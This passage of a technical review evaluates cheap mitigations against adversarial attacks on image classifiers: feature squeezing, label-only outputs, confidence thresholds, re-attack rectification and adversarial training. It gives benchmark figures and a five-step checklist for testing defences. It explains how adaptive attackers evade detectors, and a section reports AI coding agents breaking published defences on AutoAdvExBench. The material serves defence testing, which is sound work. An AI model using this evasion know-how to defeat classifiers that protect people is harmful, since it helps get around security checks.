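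Squeezing made the loss surface uneven, with many local peaks where an attack can get stuck. In untargeted tests on MNIST, the squeezed network's accuracy was 70.6 per cent under the usual 40-step attack and 39.0 per cent under 200 larger steps. It fell to 5.0 per cent only when Mosbach and colleagues repeated the longer attack from 10,000 random starting points. Accuracy was 54.1 per cent under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Testers often use attacks like SPSA to check for gradient masking, but these can also get stuck on an uneven surface.

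### Returning only labels or rounded scores

An operator can also return less information without changing the network. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals hides small changes from an attacker who estimates gradients from queries. For example, if a trial change raises the target class's logit by 0.1, a probability of 0.00001 rises to about 0.000011, and both values round to 0.00. But a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.525, and that change is still visible after rounding. The attacker can therefore get around rounding by starting from a picture of the target class, as in the partial-information attack by Ilyas and colleagues, or by making larger trial changes.

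If the service returns only the label, the attacker has to work at the boundary of the target class, as the qFool attack does. On a flat boundary, estimating the direction equally well takes only about π/2, or 1.6, times as many random directions as with exact scores. Repeating this estimate at many points along the boundary adds more queries than that.

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* compares the label-only attack HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. When the target was the runner-up class, HSJA needed an average L2 change of 1.56 on MNIST, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 1.42. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.43 and 0.16, and on ImageNet they were 40.0 and 0.16. HSJA's ImageNet change is about 26 brightness steps in a typical pixel value, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. HSJA sometimes fails to find a good solution on large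 images, and more queries might have reduced the change.

None of this affects transfer, because the attacker computes the image on a surrogate and needs no scores from the service.

### Rejecting images with low confidence

An operator can refuse to classify a suspicious image instead of trying to correct it. The possible outcomes are then the target class, the true class, another wrong class, or rejection. Rejection makes targeted attacks succeed less often but doesn't recover the true class, so a car that rejects an image of a stop sign still has to decide whether to stop.

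The simplest rule rejects an image if its highest probability is below a threshold. This works against an unaware attack that stops right at the boundary, because the target and its strongest competitor are then tied and neither can exceed 50 per cent. The attacker can respond by increasing κ, the lead in logits that Carlini and Wagner's attack demands for the target. With $K$ classes, the target's probability is then at least

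$$p_t \ge \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\kappa}}$$

With ten classes, a κ of 5 guarantees 94.3 per cent confidence, and 6.8 guarantees 99 per cent. With 1,000 classes, 99 per cent takes a κ of at most 11.5, and usually less because most classes have logits far below the target's. A higher κ requires a larger change to the image, but on an undefended network a budget of 8/255 is usually enough.

A higher κ also makes the image more likely to fool a different network. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and built attack images on one. The share that also fooled the other rose steadily with κ and came close to 100 per cent at a κ of 20. When the second network was distilled, reaching that share required a κ of 40. A confidence threshold is also useless on a distilled network, because the network assigns nearly 100 per cent confidence to almost any image, attacked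 or not.

### Feature squeezing as a detector

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposes a different test. The operator classifies each image twice, once as received and once after a filter such as bit-depth reduction or median smoothing has removed fine detail. A clean image should get similar probabilities both times, while an attacked one may not. With several filters $g_j$, the detector computes

$$s(x) = \max_j \big\|p(x) - p(g_j(x))\big\|_1$$

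and rejects the image if $s$ exceeds a threshold. If an attacked image has probabilities of 95 per cent for ostrich and 5 for cat, and the filter reverses them, the score is 1.8. The largest possible score is 2.

*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports detection accuracy of 98.8 per cent on MNIST and 87.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. These overall figures do not separate runner-up targets from least-likely ones, or missed attacks from false alarms.

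The choice of target could affect how easily the detector catches an attack. Suppose that filtering a clean photograph of a tabby changes the classifier's output from 60 per cent tabby and 40 per cent another breed to 40 per cent tabby and 60 per cent the other breed. The score is 0.4, so the operator has to set the threshold above 0.4 to avoid a false alarm. A weak attack towards the other breed could then score below the threshold and go undetected. Filtering hardly ever changes the prediction for a clean tabby to "container ship", so an attack towards that class should be easier to detect, provided that the filter removes the target class from the prediction.

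An adaptive attacker makes sure that it doesn't, by optimising the original and all the filtered versions for the same target:

$$\min_{x'}\; L_t(x') + \sum_j L_t\big(g_j(x')\big)$$

If the target class has at least 99 per cent of the probability in every version of the image, $s$ is at most 0.02. The detector then accepts the image because all the predictions agree, even though the class is wrong. The attacker can use BPDA for filters without useful gradients.

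Even an attacker who does not know about the defence may get past it with a stronger attack, since an image deep inside the target class can stay there after filtering. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks readily bypassed the multi-filter detector with little visible distortion. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the inventors of feature squeezing acknowledged that it was not a reliable defence by itself, and their detection results apply to attackers who do not know about it.

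Combining several weak defences does not necessarily produce a strong one. A 2017 paper by He and colleagues has this conclusion in its title, and Engstrom and colleagues cite it among the attacks that invalidated earlier claims. Each filter adds a term to the attacker's loss, but this helps the defender only if no small change satisfies all the terms together. Filters that remove similar detail are unlikely to rule out such a change, because a change that survives one filter will often survive the others.

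### Re-attacking a suspicious image

Detecting an adversarial image does not reveal its true class. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, proposes recovering the true class by attacking the suspicious image again. The defender increases the loss for the image's current label until the label changes, then takes the new label as the true one. This requires no training and no knowledge of the original image. If the first attack moved the image only just into the wrong class, the smallest change that moves it out should return it to the true class.

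For untargeted attacks, this recovered the true class for more than 90 per cent of images with all seven attacks on three datasets. The table gives the recovery rate for targeted attacks on VGG-19 with ImageNet images, when the defender increased a sign step until the label changed. Rank 1 is the true class and rank 2 is the runner-up.

| Recovery rate by target rank, % | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
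| Iterated gradient sign | 99.7 | 95.2 | 91.5 | 89.1 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 97.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 83.3 |
| JSMA | 99.7 | 91.4 | 87.7 | 85.2 |
| HSJA (labels only) | 72.8 | 60.2 | 56.5 | 51.7 |
| One-step gradient sign | 91.7 | 39.0 | 25.1 | 15.6 |

Recovery falls with each step down in the target's rank. One reason is that other classes may lie between the target and the true class. Another is that the re-attack can push the image towards the wrong class even when the target and the true class share a boundary. Increasing the loss of the current label lowers its logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. If the classifier gives the attacked image a probability of 50 per cent for ostrich, 35 per cent for dog and 15 per cent for cat, the re-attack favours dog, although the photograph shows a cat. This problem rarely arises when the target is the runner-up, because the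 true class is then usually the strongest competitor.

Rank 5 is still near the top of 1,000 classes. A random target would rank around 500th on average, and recovery could be much lower for such targets.

The high recovery rates also depend on the attacks making very small changes. For rank 5, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed a typical pixel value by about 0.13 brightness steps, so rounding the image to whole pixel values might have removed most of the change without any re-attack. In the untargeted tests, adding random noise to 25 copies of the image and taking a vote recovered up to 98.8 per cent of the images from the iterated attack. The one-step attack changed a typical pixel value by about 15.5 steps for rank 5, close to the 16/255 budget common in transfer experiments. Size is not the only factor, since HSJA changed the images even more but left them near the target's boundary,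 and the defender recovered about half of them.

The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the re-attack. Such an attacker could run it in advance to find an image that it moves to a third class. The attacker could also place the image in another class, just outside the target region, so that the defender's correction moves it into the target class.

False alarms also cause errors, because re-attacking a clean image makes it adversarial. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* combined the method with a detector that measures how easily an attack changes an image's label. In one ImageNet set-up, the detector caught 99.3 per cent of attacked images but also flagged 12.4 per cent of clean ones. The combined system was right on 98.2 per cent of attacked images but only 87.6 per cent of clean ones. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, it would mislabel about 124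 clean images for each attacked image it corrected.

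## How cheap mitigations compare with adversarial training

Adversarial training is the usual yardstick for other defences because it keeps much of its effect under attacks designed to defeat it. The operator attacks the training images while the network is learning, and trains the network on the results with their correct labels. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, give the standard objective, which in the notation used here is

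$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L_y(x';\theta)\Big], \qquad L_y = -\log p_y$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the true class. The inner maximum is an untargeted attack, which looks for the image within the budget on which the network does worst. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that image.

A network that met this objective well enough would also resist targeted attacks. If the inner maximum for an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the true class has more than half of the probability everywhere within the budget, so the network cannot predict a target class there. In practice, the operator can only approximate the maximum with a few steps of PGD, so a low training loss does not guarantee this resistance.

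Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into generating the attacks. Ordinary training computes one gradient per image at each update, while adversarial training with ten PGD steps computes eleven. The trained model takes no longer than usual to classify an image.

Some variants of adversarial training focus less on the worst case. Zhang and colleagues' method generates several attacked versions of each image and gives less weight to the most damaging ones. If its scaling constant is 1, a version with a loss of 3 counts about a seventh as much as one with a loss of 1. The weighting is meant to help the network withstand a larger share of random perturbations, but a targeted attacker searches for one that works, even if such perturbations are rare.

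### Accuracy on a public leaderboard

RobustBench ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. It labels these tests as untargeted. The table shows entries from April 2026 for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under untargeted attack, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8 | 0 |
| PGD training as published in 2018 | 87.1 | 44.0 |
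| Three methods for faster adversarial training | 79.8–87.2 | 43.2–44.8 |
| Best entry | 93.7 | 73.7 |

The best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench loses only about one point of clean accuracy, but it uses a very large network and 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Most adversarially trained networks lose more. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports an average clean accuracy of 87.7 per cent for 66 defended CIFAR-10 networks and 94.0 per cent for 12 undefended ones. On ImageNet, the averages were 71.7 and 75.8 per cent. The defended and undefended groups contain different architectures, so these gaps are only a rough measure of the accuracy lost to the defences. Robustness is also much harder with more classes. On CIFAR-100, the best RobustBench entry has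 75.2 per cent clean accuracy and 42.7 per cent under attack.

The faster adversarial training methods are the fairest comparison for a low-compute mitigation. They match the robustness of the 2018 method with less training, so an operator with little computing power can still use them. Label smoothing, by contrast, ended at 0.15 per cent accuracy on the same dataset and budget.

There are few targeted success rates for adversarially trained networks, but the untargeted rates give an upper limit. AutoAttack, which tries all nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10 in turn, caused an error on 21.3 per cent of the images that the best entry had classified correctly. The same attacks can therefore reach a randomly chosen target on at most 21.3 per cent of those images. On an ordinary network, a good targeted attack succeeds nearly every time.

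### JPEG, denoising and adversarial training on the same networks

In their study of image size, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also compared adversarial training with two kinds of preprocessing, JPEG compression and a denoising network. For preprocessing, they retrained each classifier on compressed or denoised clean images. For adversarial training, they fine-tuned the classifier on clean and attacked images, with up to 200 attack steps per image.

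The table shows how many times more distortion (MSE) an untargeted attack needed for a 90 per cent success rate with a defence than without one. CLIP is a large pretrained image encoder, to which the researchers added a small classifier.

| MSE relative to no defence (untargeted) | JPEG | Denoising | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, ResNet-50, 64 pixels | 1.4 | 1.4 | 23 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50, 400 pixels | 0.7 | 1.5 | 33 |
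| Food-30, CLIP, 64 pixels | 0.5 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Food-30, CLIP, 400 pixels | 0.7 | 18 | 2.2 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, 400 pixels | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| ResynthDB, CLIP, 400 pixels | 62 | 16 | 20 |

MSE squares the change, so a factor of 23 means a perturbation 4.8 times as strong. For ResNet-50 on Food-30 at 64 pixels, a typical pixel value had to move by 0.9 brightness steps without a defence, 1.1 with either filter and 4.5 with adversarial training. Targeted attacks on the adversarially trained network needed a change of 8.5 brightness steps for an average target and 10.6 for the hardest. At 400 pixels, JPEG made the untargeted attack easier.

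On Food-30, adversarial training worked best with ResNet-50. At 64 pixels, the factor was only 3.8 for MobileNet and 3.4 for EfficientNet, though both filters still did worse. With CLIP, denoising worked far better than adversarial training at every image size. This is probably because the CLIP encoder was frozen, so adversarial training could change only the small classifier behind it, while the denoiser changed the encoder's input.

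JPEG also beat adversarial training on three of the four networks on ResynthDB at 400 pixels. The undefended networks there may tell the AI generators apart by faint detail that compression removes. A mitigation can multiply the change an attack needs by a large factor here and still give little protection. With JPEG, CLIP was the most robust of all the networks, yet an untargeted attack needed a typical change of only about half a brightness step. It was the only network with a low-cost mitigation that the researchers tested against targeted attacks, which needed 0.9 steps for an average target and 1.2 for the hardest.

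Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not state whether the attack computed its gradients through the preprocessing. If it did not, the factors for JPEG and denoising are probably too high. The attack may also have used a smooth version of JPEG or changed the image after compression. On ResynthDB, the attack on ResNet-50 with JPEG needed a typical change of only 0.16 steps, most of which should disappear when a real encoder rounds the image to whole pixel values.

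### A fair test of a cheap mitigation

A tester can start with a targeted PGD attack, random targets and a budget of 8/255, and then make five checks.

1. Classify the same attacked images with the mitigation off and on, and count how many end up in the target class, the true class and another wrong class. Measure clean accuracy both times as well. This separates a mitigation that restores the right answer from one that only denies the attacker the chosen class.

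2. Raise the budget until target success reaches 100 per cent. With a budget of the full brightness range, the attacker can replace the image with a photograph of the target class, so if a deterministic classifier still resists, the attack is faulty. The budgets needed along the way also show how much distance the mitigation adds.

3. Try attacks that do not use the defended system's gradients, such as a score-based attack and transfer from the same network without the mitigation. If either does better than the white-box attack, the gradients are misleading. Transfer from an unrelated network is a poor check in a targeted test, because it often misses the target class even when there is no defence.

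4. Increase the number of steps and random restarts until success stops rising. If it keeps rising, the earlier result made the mitigation look too strong. If more steps make the attack weaker, gradient masking or a badly chosen step size is the likely cause.

5. Build an attack for this particular mitigation, using BPDA, EOT or an additional loss term as needed. This shows what remains once the attacker knows about the defence.

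RobustBench includes defences that lost accuracy in the third check. The accuracy of one network with a neural differential equation layer fell from 71.3 to 64.2 per cent when the attack included images transferred from the model it was based on. The accuracy of another network, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, fell from 18.5 to 7.4 per cent, mostly because of 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack.

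The fifth check can reverse a result. MeanSparse takes little compute to add to a trained network and suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Its developers added it to adversarially trained networks, and the table shows their accuracy under untargeted attacks with and without BPDA.

| Accuracy under attack, % | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
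|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best entry | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, another network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, best entry | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In all three cases, an apparent gain of one to two points became a loss. Even a strong standard test such as AutoAttack cannot replace an attack designed to defeat the mitigation.

### What an adaptive attack costs now

The fifth check used to require an expert's time, which gave obscure defences some practical protection. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do it instead. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 more that had been rewritten as clear exercises for a course. The agent received each defence's code and had to produce 1,000 altered images within a fixed budget. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on those images fell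 below half its accuracy on clean ones, so the benchmark measures untargeted success.

In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 published implementations and 13 of the 24 exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 exercises but only about one in eight of the published implementations. In the final version, Claude Opus 4 broke 30 per cent of the published implementations and 79 per cent of the exercises, and the best combination of agents broke 37 and 87 per cent. Newer models would probably do better, because coding agents have improved considerably since then.

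Most failures were programming failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 of these and an iterated attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Misleading gradients caused the remaining failures, and the agents never correctly repaired them. Giving the agents a published attack on the defence didn't noticeably help.

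Using the models cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At $0.51 and one success in eight, each broken defence costs about $4, excluding the GPU. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction each take a few lines of code, and BPDA is a well-known way to get around them, so the success rate on the exercises is probably the better guide for such mitigations. An operator can use the same agents to test a mitigation before relying on it.

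### Attackers who cannot adapt

A weak mitigation works best against an attacker who never sees it. Fenaux and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, because operators keep the weights secret, and argue that query limits can stop most black-box attacks. The attacker then has to rely on perturbations transferring from another model. In that case, JPEG compression may remove a weak perturbation with little effort, which helps an operator who cannot retrain the classifier.

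Filtering helps mainly against attackers who know how to optimise an image but do not account for a common filter. The cropped, masked or blurred phishing pages described in the first section contained no fine perturbation for a filter to remove.

Keeping the defence secret could enlarge that group. Fenaux and colleagues tested this with nine untargeted transfer attacks on 181 networks, using perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The best attack lowered the accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 networks by 4.6 points when the surrogate was undefended and by 17.2 points when it was defended. On ImageNet, the drop rose from 3.7 to about 8 points.

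Undefended surrogates were much better against undefended networks. On CIFAR-10, they lowered accuracy by 71 points on average, compared with 15 to 22 points for defended surrogates. Awad and colleagues had found robust surrogates slightly better even against undefended networks, but they used a budget two to four times as large. An attacker with a small budget therefore has some reason to find out whether the network is defended.

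Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate what that information is worth. For one ImageNet attack, the network's error rates were as follows.

| Error rate, % (untargeted) | Undefended network | Defended network |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.8 | 36.4 |

If the operator announces that the network is defended, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.4 per cent. If the operator keeps the choice secret, the best strategy is to run an undefended network 21.5 per cent of the time. The attacker then has to allow for both possibilities, and the expected error rate falls to 36.1 per cent.

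Disclosure made no difference in seven of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and the operator lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points in the other 11. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the operator lost nothing from disclosure on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. These losses are small because a sensible attacker already assumes that the network is defended. The much larger difference between 4.6 and 17.2 points is what an attacker loses by assuming that it is undefended.

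An operator might disclose that it uses a filter but not which one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested this kind of secrecy with the same classifier behind every filter. They used EOT to build each attack image through one public diffusion-based purifier, then sent the image through eight others, including a mean filter, JPEG compression and several diffusion models. With a budget of only 4/255, the untargeted attack succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time on average. Switching between such filters at random would therefore add little protection.

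Images built through weak filters transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers, so the attacker's choice of purifier matters. The attacker also needs the classifier or a close copy, which is realistic when the operator puts a private filter in front of a public model.

Secrecy may help more against targeted attacks, but there is little evidence for this. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that most of the transfer attacks they tested almost never reached the target class at 4/255. A low success rate on a filtered system is therefore weak evidence that the filter works, unless the tester also sends the same images to the unfiltered classifier.
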